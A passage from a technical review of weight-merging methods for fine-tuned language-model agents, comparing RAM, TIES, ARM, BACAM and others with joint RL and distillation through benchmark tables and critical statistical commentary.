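$$\tau_{\text{merged},i} = \begin{cases} 0 & c_i = 0 \\ \lambda_t\,\tau_{t,i} & c_i = 1 \text{, changed only by agent } t \\ \frac{1}{c_i}\sum_{t} \tau_{t,i} & c_i \ge 2 \text{, summed over the agents that changed it} \end{cases}$$

In plain RAM, $\lambda_t = 1$. RAM+ enlarges the unique updates to make up for what averaging does to the shared ones. Suppose an agent's skill is the sum of a shared contribution $S$ and a unique contribution $U$, and averaging shrinks the shared part by a fraction $r$. Restoring the total requires

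$$(1-r)S + \lambda_t U = S + U \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda_t = 1 + r\,\frac{S}{U}$$

RAM+ replaces $S/U$ with the ratio of shared to unique parameter counts, capped at 2, and sets $r = 0.1$. This assumes that every changed parameter contributes equally to the skill.

In the earlier four-parameter example, the task vectors were (0.8, 0, 0.2, −0.4) and (0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6). The first two parameters are unique and the last two are shared, so RAM gives (0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Each agent has two shared parameters and one unique one, so RAM+ multiplies the unique values by 1.2 and gives (0.96, 0.72, 0.3, 0.1).

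*Behavior Knowledge Merge* presents RAM as a way to keep unique updates from being diluted, but untrimmed TIES also does this. In the example, untrimmed TIES gives (0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6), which differs from RAM's result only in the fourth parameter, where the two updates conflict.

Trimming probably hurt TIES more in this experiment. The researchers set it to keep between 10% and 30% of each vector's entries. Training had changed about half of the tool and memory agents' parameters, so TIES discarded at least a third of the tool agent's changes and almost half of the memory agent's.

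### Results for three merged agents

The main comparison has twelve measures, four for each domain. Averaging them by domain shows where the merges gained and lost.

| Average score | Coding | Tool use | Memory | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 48.70 |
| Coding agent | 40.7 | 52.3 | 55.0 | 49.35 |
| Tool agent | 35.5 | 73.6 | 53.3 | 54.16 |
| Memory agent | 40.8 | 53.6 | 78.9 | 57.77 |
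| The right specialist for each domain | 40.7 | 73.6 | 78.9 | 64.43 |
| Task arithmetic | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 | 58.28 |
| TIES | 41.5 | 62.4 | 76.2 | 60.02 |
| DARE + task arithmetic | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 63.33 |
| RAM | 41.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 64.82 |
| RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 66.55 |

RAM+ scores higher than any single agent and about two points higher than a system that sends each task to the right specialist. Merging would be useful even if it only matched that system's score, because the system would have to store three models.

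RAM+'s lead over the specialists is less certain than the scores suggest. On one function-calling subset, RAM+ beats the tool agent by 70.83 to 58.33. Scores on this subset differ by multiples of about 4 points, which suggests that it has only 24 cases and that RAM+ leads by three. Another table in the paper gives RAM+ 66.67 on the same subset, one case fewer. Scores on a second subset differ by multiples of 6.25 points, which is consistent with 16 cases. The researchers also chose $r = 0.1$ because, of the five values they compared, it had the best average on these same twelve measures.

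The paper's appendix has results on more measures, and there the lead disappears.

| Average over the full set | Own specialist | Task arithmetic | RAM | RAM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 16 measures | 50.92 | 48.54 | 49.64 | 49.04 |
| Tool use, 13 measures | 77.74 | 72.86 | 77.51 | 77.45 |
| Memory, 13 measures | 78.36 | 66.89 | 76.08 | 77.57 |

The specialist scores higher than the merged model in every domain, but never by more than 2.3 points. These figures support the claim that a single merged model can come close to three specialists, which is more modest than the paper's claim but still valuable.

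The coding column is a weak test of merging because the memory agent codes about as well as the coding agent. A merged model could lose everything specific to the coding agent and still score well. RAM averages most of the coding agent's changes with those of other agents. Only the 6.3% that are unique to the coding agent, about 0.2% of the model's parameters, are exempt from this averaging.

The most direct evidence of how much dilution explains comes from adding only the unique part of one agent's vector to the base model. This improved performance in the agent's own domain and did almost no harm elsewhere, but cutting the update to a third of its size removed most of the benefit.

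The DARE result is harder to explain by dilution. DARE leaves the expected update unchanged, so with the same merging coefficient it should dilute unique updates as much as task arithmetic does. Yet adding DARE raised the tool-use average from 61.6 to 73.6. Either the two merges used different coefficients, or something besides dilution was lowering task arithmetic's score.

RAM also did well on a second set of agents, trained from Llama 3.2 3B for maths, search and tool use. On one measure of how well the merged models still followed ordinary instructions, TIES and the DARE merges lost about 11 points, compared with 2.5 for RAM and 1.1 for task arithmetic. Merging the three Qwen agents took 75 seconds with RAM and more than 400 with TIES or DARE.

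### When merging RL models fails

*Sparsity Curse* reports much worse results for models trained by RL on maths and code. The researchers suggest that RAM worked on its agents because their updates were relatively dense, like those of SFT. That is true of the tool and memory agents, but the coding agent's update was sparser than any in their study.

Merging two 7-billion-parameter maths models, which score 72.5% and 80.1% on the MATH competition problems, produced models worse than either. Uniform averaging scored 63.0%, task arithmetic 54.3% and RAM 53.5%, all below the 71.5% that the base model scores without RL. Merging a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model with a coding model of the same size also lowered performance. The two models score 32.9% and 36.6% on HumanEval, while the standard merges scored between 9.8% and 16.5%.

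Opposite signs cannot easily explain this. In the maths and coding pair, both models changed 18.5% of the parameters but moved only 1.9% in opposite directions. RAM kept the unique updates whole, and the HumanEval score still fell to 14.6%. Unique updates can therefore harm other skills more than they did in the RAM experiments.

*Sparsity Curse* offers the explanation that separate RL runs find different narrow solutions, whose average is not itself a solution. As evidence, it compares the activations of merged and unmerged models, projected onto two dimensions. The merged SFT model's activations lie in a region that its parents' activations also occupy, while the merged RL model's lie in a thinly occupied region. The projection leaves out a third of the variation, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

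The contrast with SFT is also less clear than it seems. Averaging two SFT models that score 71.5% and 45.5% on MATH produced a model that scores 71.9%, far above their mean of 58.5%. But the base model also scores 71.5%, so averaging may just have undone the damage from one SFT run.

The scoring may also be unreliable. The coding model gets 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on the much easier GSM8K, probably because the scoring program could not read the format of its answers. Some of the merged models' drops in score could have the same cause.

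The paper's own rule, SAR-Merging, did better. Where two updates have opposite signs, it keeps the one with the higher Fisher information, and elsewhere it adds them. It then drops some of the smaller unique changes at random and rescales. It scored 70.8% on MATH for the 7B pair and 30.9% on HumanEval for the maths and coding pair. Each score is still below that of the weaker parent in its pair.

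### Merging compared with joint RL

Merging is meant to replace training one model on all the tasks together, but none of these experiments includes such a model for comparison. *To Mix or To Merge* does. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then used RL to train five specialists from that model, one each in maths, coding, science, instruction following and agentic tool use. They also used RL to train a joint model on all five data sets. In the table, distillation means training one model to match the specialists' predictions on text that the model itself generates.

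| Score | BFCL v3 (function calls) | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before RL | 50.1 | 48.0 |
| The right specialist for each domain | 59.1 | 60.2 |
| Uniform average | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 59.3 | 60.2 |
| TIES | 61.7 | 61.0 |
| Distillation | 61.4 | 61.6 |
| Joint RL | 60.7 | 61.2 |

TIES scored within a point of joint RL on both measures. Dividing each of the five updates by five in the uniform average lost more than half of the gain from RL, which fits the dilution argument well. Plain task arithmetic recovered that loss with a larger coefficient, so special treatment of unique parameters was unnecessary here.

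Merging specialists from different domains may even have improved tool use. None of the other four specialists improved at function calling through its own training, but merging the agent specialist with the coding specialist raised its score from 59.1 to 62.3, and merging it with the maths specialist raised it to 61.5. Merging it with the science specialist made no real difference.

Joint RL took about 10,050 GPU hours, compared with 15,780 for the five specialists. When each approach had 1,000 training steps in total, joint RL was 4.15 points better on average. Anyone who hasn't already trained specialists therefore has a reason to train jointly.

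But the merged model was better than the joint model at checking its own work. The researchers asked each model to judge whether its solutions were right after reading its full reasoning. The merged model scored 82.3 and the joint model 58.1, while the SFT model they started from scored 83.3.

### A test on AppWorld

McClendon compared merging with joint RL on AppWorld, which has longer tasks. Three models started from Qwen3-8B and went through about ten rounds of RL. One specialist trained on tasks of difficulty 1, the other on tasks of difficulty 2, and the joint model on both. The specialists therefore differ in the difficulty of their training tasks, not in the kind of work they do.

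Training used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here the rank $r$ was 16, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The product has the same dimensions as $W_0$, so it gives an ordinary task vector. The test set has 168 tasks. An agent completes a task if it passes all of that task's checks, and the last column gives the average share of checks passed.

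| Model | Tasks completed | Completed, % | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11 | 6.6 | – |
| Difficulty-1 specialist | 21 | 12.5 | 0.379 |
| Difficulty-2 specialist | 23 | 13.7 | 0.523 |
| TIES merge | 24 | 14.3 | 0.446 |
| RAM+ merge | 26 | 15.5 | 0.459 |
| Joint RL | 27 | 16.1 | 0.539 |

The specialists, the merges and the joint model did not differ significantly in task completion. The joint model solved 14 tasks that the RAM+ merge failed, and the merge solved 13 that the joint model failed.

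A non-significant difference does not prove that two models are equally good. With these counts, a 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about 5.5 points in favour of the merge to 6.7 points in favour of the joint model. RL improved the joint model by only 9.5 points, so the data are compatible with a merge that loses more than two thirds of that gain. The test could not even distinguish the joint model from a single specialist. To show equivalence, a researcher would have to decide in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Narrowing the interval to two points either way would take about 1,500 tasks.

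The joint model clearly beat both merges on the share of checks passed, which is a more sensitive measure (p = 0.005 against RAM+ and 0.001 against TIES). McClendon warns against reading much into this, because the difficulty-2 specialist also beats the merges on this measure but not on completed tasks, and because, with only one training run per model, a second joint run might differ just as much. These cautions are fair, but the share of checks passed was also the training reward, so it directly measures what RL had taught these agents, and merging seems to have lost some of it.

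McClendon also examined why RAM+ and TIES gave such similar results. The specialists' supports overlapped by about 65%, but the cosine similarity between their task vectors was only 0.06 to 0.10. Two random LoRA updates have a cosine similarity below 0.0001, and two checkpoints from the same run reach about 0.8, so the specialists had learned a little in common.

RAM's distinction between shared and unique parameters means little in this setting. A LoRA product changes nearly every entry of the matrices it is added to, and both specialists adapted the same matrices. RAM then counts a parameter as unique when one specialist's change is above the threshold and the other's is below it, even if the two changes are similar in size. With a threshold of 0.00001, for example, a parameter that one specialist changed by 0.000012 and the other by 0.000009 counts as unique to the first. Most other parameters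 count as shared, so RAM averages updates that are almost unrelated. This halves each update, which is the dilution RAM was designed to prevent.

McClendon infers from the geometry that RAM comes close to uniform averaging here, since the experiment did not include a uniform average. RAM+ would still scale the remaining 35% or so of each support by about 1.2, so the two rules are not identical.

### Merging agents that search for information

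In a larger comparison, *Exploring Information Seeking Agent Consolidation* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 merging methods on three agents, each trained by SFT on 4,500 trajectories. One searches the web, one reads long documents, and one looks up passages in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The alternative to merging was data mixing, which means training one model on all 13,500 trajectories.

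The table shows selected results for Qwen3-30B-A3B. BrowseComp questions require persistent web searching, DocBench questions are about real documents, and HotPotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. The composite score combines all eight benchmarks for the three kinds of agent and penalises a model that fails at any one kind.

| Score | GAIA | BrowseComp | DocBench | HotPotQA | Composite |
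|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web agent | 62.1 | 21.0 | 79.6 | 34.1 | 63.0 |
| Document agent | 68.9 | 13.5 | 81.8 | 28.3 | 61.7 |
| Wikipedia agent | 23.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 30.8 |
| Data mixing | 64.1 | 28.0 | 83.3 | 38.0 | 71.1 |
| RegMean++ | 61.2 | 19.5 | 79.0 | 44.3 | 67.5 |
| TIES | 62.1 | 14.5 | 79.8 | 25.0 | 54.6 |
| Uniform average | 60.2 | 18.5 | 81.4 | 18.6 | 53.0 |

RegMean++ was the best merge. Unlike RegMean, it uses the inputs that reach each layer in the merged model rather than in the donors. It came within four points of data mixing here and within two on a 4-billion-parameter model, and it beat data mixing by three points when the 30B agents had trained with LoRA. It ranked in the top two in all three settings, which makes luck a less likely explanation, even with 26 methods compared.

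Most merges scored poorly on the Wikipedia questions. Uniform averaging scored 18.6 on HotPotQA, lower than any of the three agents being merged. The Wikipedia agent had learned to give much shorter answers than the others, and HotPotQA requires an exact match, so answer format may explain part of the loss. Yan and colleagues also point out that the web and document agents use their tools in similar ways, which makes them easier to combine.

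Some methods' scores depended heavily on whether the agents were trained with full fine-tuning or LoRA. WUDI's composite score fell from 66.2 with full fine-tuning to 8.5 with LoRA, and its GAIA score fell to 9.7. RAM+ had composite scores of 46.3 with full fine-tuning and 56.1 with LoRA. Those scores may not be a fair test of RAM+, because Yan and colleagues describe it as reordering neurons and weighting them by their activations, which is not the published rule.

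Merging did less damage than data mixing to skills outside the training data. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, data mixing lowered the original model's score by 1.8 points for the 30B model, 11.9 for the 4B model and 12.8 with LoRA. Merging with RegMean++ raised the score by 0.9 points in the first case and lowered it by 2.4 and 7.3 in the other two.

Yan and colleagues report about 1,960 GPU hours for data mixing and under 20 for most merges. The merging figures exclude training the three agents, which covers the same 13,500 trajectories and should take about as long in total as data mixing. Merging therefore saves compute for someone who already has the agents, or who wants to add a fourth without training on everything again.

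Adding skills by training on them one after another worked badly. When Yan and colleagues trained a single model on web, document and Wikipedia trajectories in that order, its GAIA score rose from 62.1 to 65.6 and then fell to 19.4. A merge that treats its donors symmetrically avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on the order in which the agents were trained.

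## Do merged agents hold up over many turns?

An agent's action partly determines what it observes next, so one bad choice can spoil the rest of an episode. *ARM* (Feng, Chen et al., 2026) describes a merged model handling an airline customer in τ-bench. The model tried to change the passengers on a reservation and got an error. It then cancelled the reservation and tried to book a new one, but the payment did not match the price. It retried the same booking many times and failed the task.

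With $c_t$ for the context at step $t$, as before, the probability of a whole trajectory $\xi$ is

$$P(\xi) = P(o_1)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid c_t)\,P(o_{t+1} \mid c_t, a_t)$$

Merging changes only $\pi$, the model's choice of action, but each choice also changes the contexts that follow.

### How errors add up

If an agent gets each of $N$ independent steps right with probability $p$ and cannot undo a mistake, it completes the task with probability $p^N$.

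| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 97% | 86% | 54% | 22% |

A merge that lowers per-call reliability from 99% to 97% would barely change the score on a test of single calls, but it would lower the success rate over 20 steps by about 27 points.

Steps in real tasks are not independent, and one step can make later errors more or less likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how a model's earlier mistakes, still visible in its context, make later ones more likely. It also estimated from transcripts that about 48% of ALFWorld failures and 33% of WebShop failures resemble this pattern. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites repeated runs of the same tasks in which one unusual tool call raised the rate of deviation in the next call by 22.7 percentage points.

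On the other hand, agents can notice and correct their mistakes. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error also recovered from 56.8% of later ones. If an agent that is 97% reliable at each step repaired half of its errors, its chance of completing 20 steps would rise from 54% to 74%. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on chains of 20 dependent tasks. The model solved 94.9% of the tasks when they were given individually, so it would complete about 35% of the chains if errors were independent, but it completed 72.7%. Part of that gap comes from the grading, which skips some intermediate checks.

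The formula is therefore a poor forecast for any particular agent, but small losses at each step can still matter. RL may make agents especially vulnerable to them. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that a base model assigned an RL-trained agent's individual actions about the same probability as its own. But over a whole successful trajectory, the log of the ratio of the RL model's probability to the base model's reached about 228. Much of the skill apparently consists of many small shifts in action probabilities, and a merge could weaken all of them without making any single action look wrong.

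### ARM: choosing a merge and repairing it

Feng and colleagues merged three public specialists made from Qwen3-8B by SFT. One had trained on customer service, one on office work across several apps, and one on shopping and operating-system tasks. They tested the results in six environments, including two that no specialist had trained for: DB-bench, which involves querying databases, and ALFWorld. Their method, ARM (agent-role merging), looks for neurons that matter when the agent acts:

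1. Merge the specialists with several standard rules to get a pool of candidates.
2. Run the specialists and candidates on recorded trajectories. Measure how strongly each neuron responds on the tokens that matter most in each environment, such as a tool call or the final answer.
3. In every layer, list the most active neurons for each environment. Call the specialist's list $S_{\text{spec}}$ and the candidate's $S_{\text{cand}}$, and compute their overlap: $$\text{overlap} = \frac{|S_{\text{cand}} \cap S_{\text{spec}}|}{|S_{\text{cand}} \cup S_{\text{spec}}|}$$
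4. Keep the candidate with the highest average overlap.
5. Find the environments where this candidate is weak on development tasks. For each one, copy the specialist's most active neurons into the candidate, except those on the candidate's lists for other environments.

For example, if the specialist's list is {1, 2, 3, 4} and the candidate's is {2, 3, 4, 7}, they share three of the five neurons listed, an overlap of 0.6. If the candidate also relies on neuron 3 in another environment, ARM copies only neurons 1, 2 and 4. ARM copies a neuron by replacing all its incoming and outgoing weights within its block.

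| Score | WebShop | Operating system | τ-bench | OfficeBench | DB-bench | ALFWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.5 | 13.2 | 32.0 | 2.9 | 41.3 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Best specialist in each environment | 64.8 | 29.2 | 43.8 | 37.5 | 45.7 | 44.0 | 44.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 61.8 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 15.5 | 38.3 | 10.0 | 29.3 |
| TIES | 50.6 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 32.0 | 36.2 |
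| Uniform average | 63.8 | 27.1 | 19.1 | 49.8 | 44.7 | 46.0 | 41.8 |
| ARM | 62.9 | 35.4 | 28.5 | 44.9 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 44.6 |

ARM's average matches the average from choosing the best specialist for each environment, but it retained the specialists' skills very unevenly. On τ-bench, ARM scored 15 points below the specialist and also below the base model, which had no agent training from this project. On OfficeBench, it scored 7 points above the specialist. That gain could be chance, since the test has only 106 tasks, but the loss on τ-bench is probably real.

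The other specialists in each merge may explain the difference. On τ-bench, the office and shopping specialists scored about 16, half the base model's score, so their training had damaged the skill τ-bench tests, and some of that damage carried over to the merged model. On OfficeBench, the other two specialists scored about the same as the base model.

ARM's result came mostly from its selection step, which picked the uniform average. That average already scored 41.8, and copying neurons added 2.8 points. The copying raised the τ-bench score from 19.1 to 28.5 but lowered the OfficeBench score from 49.8 to 44.9. Feng and colleagues ran the other merging rules at default settings, which puts task arithmetic at a disadvantage because it depends heavily on its coefficient.

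With specialists fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B, ARM averaged 45.7, compared with 41.2 for the best specialists. The whole lead came from DB-bench and ALFWorld, where fine-tuning had made every specialist worse than the base model. In the four environments the specialists were trained for, ARM averaged 38.8, compared with 41.4 for the best specialists.

The repair fixed some of the small errors that ruin long tasks. With the Qwen2.5 specialists, the number of OfficeBench episodes that ended in an unreadable answer fell from 9 to 5 out of 106. In one failure, the unrepaired merge wrapped a valid action in an extra pair of quotation marks, so the environment rejected it.

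### Which long tasks suffer

Agents that operate a phone or computer through its screen show the same pattern. *AgentPatch* (Shao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) merged such an agent with one for web search and one for examining images. On a visual search test, the image specialist scored 84.1, and seven of eight merging methods scored at least 74.8. On AndroidWorld, a set of multi-step phone tasks, the screen-operating specialist scored 71.2, and the merged models scored between 38.0 and 59.2. In one case, the merged model found the right file but tapped it instead of holding it down, as the specialist would have, and got stuck in an "Open with" menu.

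Their repair method, AgentPatch, raised the best merge's AndroidWorld score from 59.2 to 63.6. Its last step moves neurons that are active during decisive actions 2% of the way towards the specialist, which raised the average over phone and desktop tasks from 39.8 to 41.3. Moving random neurons instead lowered the average to 35.7. Such a small change should do very little, so the four-point drop suggests that the scores are noisy or that long tasks are extremely sensitive to small changes. In either case, the 1.5-point gain is weak evidence that the last step helps.

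A robotics experiment separates shorter tasks from longer ones more clearly. In *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Liu, Dao and colleagues (2026) trained 9-billion-parameter models to control simulated robots by calling tools for up to 100 turns. They merged a tabletop specialist with a kitchen specialist. The longest tabletop tasks are in LIBERO-10.

| Success, % | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
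|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.5 | 17.0 | 29.5 | 6.5 |
| Tabletop specialist | 91.0 | 95.5 | 57.5 | 40.0 |
| Uniform average | 80.0 | 81.0 | 52.0 | 21.0 |
| Joint RL | 81.5 | 95.5 | 57.5 | 28.5 |
| Distillation | 88.0 | 96.0 | 66.0 | 41.5 |

Weight averaging lost 10% to 15% of the specialist's success rate on the three sets of shorter tasks and nearly half on the longer tasks in LIBERO-10. Joint RL also did poorly on those longer tasks, but distillation from the specialists kept the skill.

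Merging does not always fail on long tasks, though. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) merged specialists in maths, instruction following and software engineering in *MOPD*. On SWE-bench Verified, the engineering specialist solved 51.2% of the issues, and the model merged by task arithmetic solved 48.8%, the same as joint RL. Uniform averaging solved only 39.6%, so the size of the coefficient mattered a lot here too.

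Differences in how the specialists were trained may explain the contrast. Ma and colleagues first trained one model with broad SFT, which brought its SWE-bench Verified score to 35.8%, and then trained every specialist from that model with RL. Liu and colleagues trained each specialist separately from the base model, using SFT and then RL. A merge may hold up better when all the specialists have learned the same loop and output formats in a shared SFT stage, so that their task vectors contain only what RL added, but neither paper tests this directly.

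Another option is to leave the specialists unmerged and switch between them during an episode. *WeAct* (Shi, Yin et al., 2026) trained separate LoRA adapters for planning, searching and writing. Loading them in that order averaged 45.5% on eight research benchmarks, compared with 35.7% for the best merge of the same adapters. The fixed order may have helped, but letting the model choose when to switch still averaged 43.2%. Merging the adapters evidently lost some of their skill.

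### BACAM: learning the merge in the environment

ARM measures neurons on recorded trajectories, which may not include the situations a merged agent encounters. BACAM (behaviour-aware continual agent merging), which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, runs the merged agent itself. It can also merge specialists one at a time, as they become available. After adding a specialist, the developer can discard its weights but must keep its environment and practice tasks.

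Let $\theta_{\text{old}}$ be the current merged model and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ the next specialist. BACAM gives each parameter a gate $g$ between 0 and 1:

$$\theta(g) = \theta_{\text{old}} + g \odot (\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}})$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each gate multiplies its own parameter's difference. If a weight is 0.50 in the old model and 0.70 in the specialist, a gate of 0.5 sets it to 0.60. All gates start at 0 and change as follows:

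1. Run the candidate model on 20 episodes of the new task and 20 of each earlier task.
2. At every token the candidate wrote, compare its predictions $p$ with those of a teacher, $q$. The teacher is the new specialist on the new task and the old merged model on earlier tasks.
3. Adjust the gates by gradient descent to bring the candidate closer to the specialist, while keeping its drift on earlier tasks below a limit.
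4. Repeat from step 1 with the updated candidate, for three rounds in total.

The two comparisons use different measures:

$$D_{\text{new}} = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}, \qquad D_{\text{old}} = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The first is large when the candidate gives low probability to a token that is likely under the specialist. The second is large when the candidate gives high probability to a token that is unlikely under the old model. BACAM gives action tokens as much total weight as the reasoning text, which is usually much longer. It also slows changes to the gates in blocks of weights where learning the new task would harm performance on an earlier one.

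Li and colleagues merged four specialists that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL. The BFCL column below covers multi-turn tasks in which every turn must be right, and MuSiQue questions require several searches.

| Success, % | WebShop | BFCL, multi-turn | MuSiQue | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0 | 7.0 | 12.5 | 20.7 | 15.7 | 11.2 |
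| The right specialist for each task | 78.0 | 30.0 | 24.3 | 98.6 | 91.0 | 64.4 |
| ALFWorld specialist on every task | 1.8 | 16.0 | 14.9 | 98.6 | 91.0 | 44.5 |
| Uniform average | 4.8 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 35.0 | 37.3 | 19.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 32.0 | 2.0 | 20.8 | 66.4 | 58.2 | 35.9 |
| RAM | 34.6 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 56.4 | 53.0 | 33.2 |
| WUDI | 38.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 72.1 | 70.2 | 41.1 |
| BACAM | 77.2 | 38.0 | 23.8 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 62.8 |

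BACAM averages 62.82%, which is 21.69 points above WUDI, the next best merge, and 1.6 points below using the right specialist for each benchmark. It roughly matches the specialists on WebShop and MuSiQue but falls short on ALFWorld. Its 8-point lead over the tool specialist is a difference of 8 tasks out of 100, which could be chance.

Among the other merges, WUDI has a lower average than the ALFWorld specialist used alone. The average counts ALFWorld twice, which favours the specialist, but WUDI leads by less than two points even when ALFWorld is counted once. On multi-turn function calls, every other merge scored between 0% and 2%, worse than the base model and all four specialists. In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, RAM had kept nearly all of a tool agent's skill on a test where a program checked the structure of each call. The other donors were different there,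 so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a good score on single calls can be a poor guide to performance over a whole conversation.

Some merges also took more steps than the specialist. In WebShop, with a limit of 15 steps, WUDI averaged 10.0, while BACAM and the specialist both averaged 6.1. M2A's plain merge of an agent and a reasoner had the opposite problem and halved the number of steps. The TIES merge often completed WebShop tasks only partially, earning 62 points out of 100 on average but fully completing only 38.4% of the tasks.

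BACAM also did well on Llama 3.1 8B, averaging 49.5%, compared with 17.7% for the best other merge and 53.3% for using the right specialist for each task. However, its results depend on the order in which specialists are added. Across four orders on Qwen, the final average ranged from 56.0% to 62.8%, and the headline result comes from the best order. The WebShop score was 77.2% when its specialist was added first and between 56.8% and 63.0% when it was added later. Adding a fifth specialist, for airline customer service, to a version that used fewer episodes lowered every earlier score by 1.4 to 7.1 points.

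### Is the gain from merging or from training?

BACAM is a learned merge, and it is closer to ordinary fine-tuning than the word "merging" suggests. For a training loss $\mathcal{L}$, the gradient of the gates is

$$\nabla_g \mathcal{L} = (\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}}) \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

This is the usual fine-tuning gradient multiplied by the difference between the two models. There are as many gates as parameters. The main restriction is that each weight must stay between its old value and the specialist's, whereas fine-tuning could move it anywhere.

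Before the first gradient step, every gate is at 0, so the candidate is identical to the WebShop specialist and averages 26.9%. The final average was 44.0% with one practice episode per task in each round, 58.7% with six, and 62.8% with 20. All the improvement over the WebShop specialist therefore came through training, although the other specialists' weights determined the directions in which training could change the candidate's weights.

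A researcher could separate the two contributions by training a model's weights directly, using the same episodes and teachers. Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't include such a model. The closest method in it is Expert Merging, which also learns from the specialists' predictions but averaged only 17.2%. Expert Merging uses far fewer coefficients and trains on the specialists' own episodes, and either difference could explain its low score.

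Training could account for much of the gain, judging by distillation in other studies. Liu and colleagues' distilled model started from a shared SFT model, without merging, and its average over tabletop and kitchen tasks rose from 49.4% to 58.9%, two points above the specialists. Its training used 3,072 episodes, while BACAM's three merging stages used about 540. Restricting each weight to the range between two trained models may therefore make learning more efficient, but the tasks and models are too different to be sure.

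Some developers combine merging with distillation. *Mint-Agent* (2026) merged a financial reasoning specialist and a research agent with TIES, then distilled both specialists into the merged model. On one set of research tasks, the research agent scored 72.2%, the merged model 66.7% and the distilled model 69.9%. Merging alone kept most of the skill, and distillation recovered about half of the loss. The paper does not test distillation into an unmerged model, which would show whether the merge was a useful starting point.

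ARM and BACAM also require different resources. ARM needed 1,240 recorded trajectories and about 12 GPU-hours to choose among six candidates, then less than 20 minutes to merge and copy neurons. BACAM needs working environments and gradients for the whole model, which Li and colleagues computed on eight RTX 5090 GPUs. Unlike RL, BACAM needs no rewards or correct answers, because the specialists supply the training signal.

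*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method between the two. Each specialist solves problems from its own domain. The method discards the wrong answers, records statistics of every layer's inputs on the rest, and then solves one linear system per layer, much as RegMean does. Running it on Li and colleagues' four agents would show how much of BACAM's gain can be achieved with data from the specialists' own episodes but without gradient steps.

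## How is merging used in open-weight models?

Companies now merge agents with hundreds of billions of parameters, much larger than most of the research models above. How well this works depends on who does the merging. A developer that merges its own specialists can train them to fit together and keep training the merged model afterwards, while someone who downloads published checkpoints has to merge them as they are. Users of small adapters combine several for the same model with almost no compute.

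### Merging specialists before release

ByteDance described an early case in the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025). UI-TARS-2 operates computers and phones through their screens. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 23 billion of its 230 billion parameters for each token. ByteDance started from one SFT model and ran RL separately for finding information online, general web tasks, browser games, and tasks that also involve a terminal and other tools. It then took a weighted average of the resulting models' parameters.

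ByteDance chose merging over joint RL because the environments differ so much in their actions and length that training on all of them at once was unstable and too expensive. The UI-TARS-2 report states, without giving scores, that on tasks needing several skills, the merged model does almost as well as the best specialist in each domain. UI-TARS-2 scored 47.5% on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, compared with 43.0% for its SFT version, and 73.3% on AndroidWorld, compared with 64.6%. These figures do not separate the effect of RL from that of merging.

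*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* criticises UI-TARS-2 for diluting each specialist's update through this kind of interpolation, but the paper's evidence comes from much smaller agents.

Alibaba also used merging as the last step in making Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter research agent, by taking a weighted average of the parameters of model variants. According to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), the variants had the same base model but different strengths, and the merged model matched the best variant in each area. Again, the report includes no comparison of scores.

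Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, merged specialist models for science and maths, coding, and agentic tool use into a 560-billion-parameter model. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) explains that mixing the domains in one RL run had hurt performance, partly because response lengths differ so much between domains. Meituan rescaled the three task vectors to balance their sizes, dropped entries at random as in DARE, and removed entries whose sign was in the minority. It then trained the merged model with a final round of general RL. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor that also combines specialists, through "model-level and data-level merging".

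*K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. The team used RL to train five specialists from one checkpoint, one each for web search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following. The instruction-following specialist also learned to admit when it did not know an answer. Merging all five took a few minutes.

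The team used two merging rules. A routed block learns only from the tokens that the router sends to it, so the specialists may change quite different blocks. For these blocks, the router and the normalisation weights, the team used RAM, which keeps a change made by only one specialist at full size. Every token passes through the attention layers and the shared blocks, so there all specialists change the same matrices. For those matrices, the team used ISO-merger, which starts from the singular value decomposition of the base weights:

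$$W_0 = U_0 \Sigma_0 V_0^\top$$

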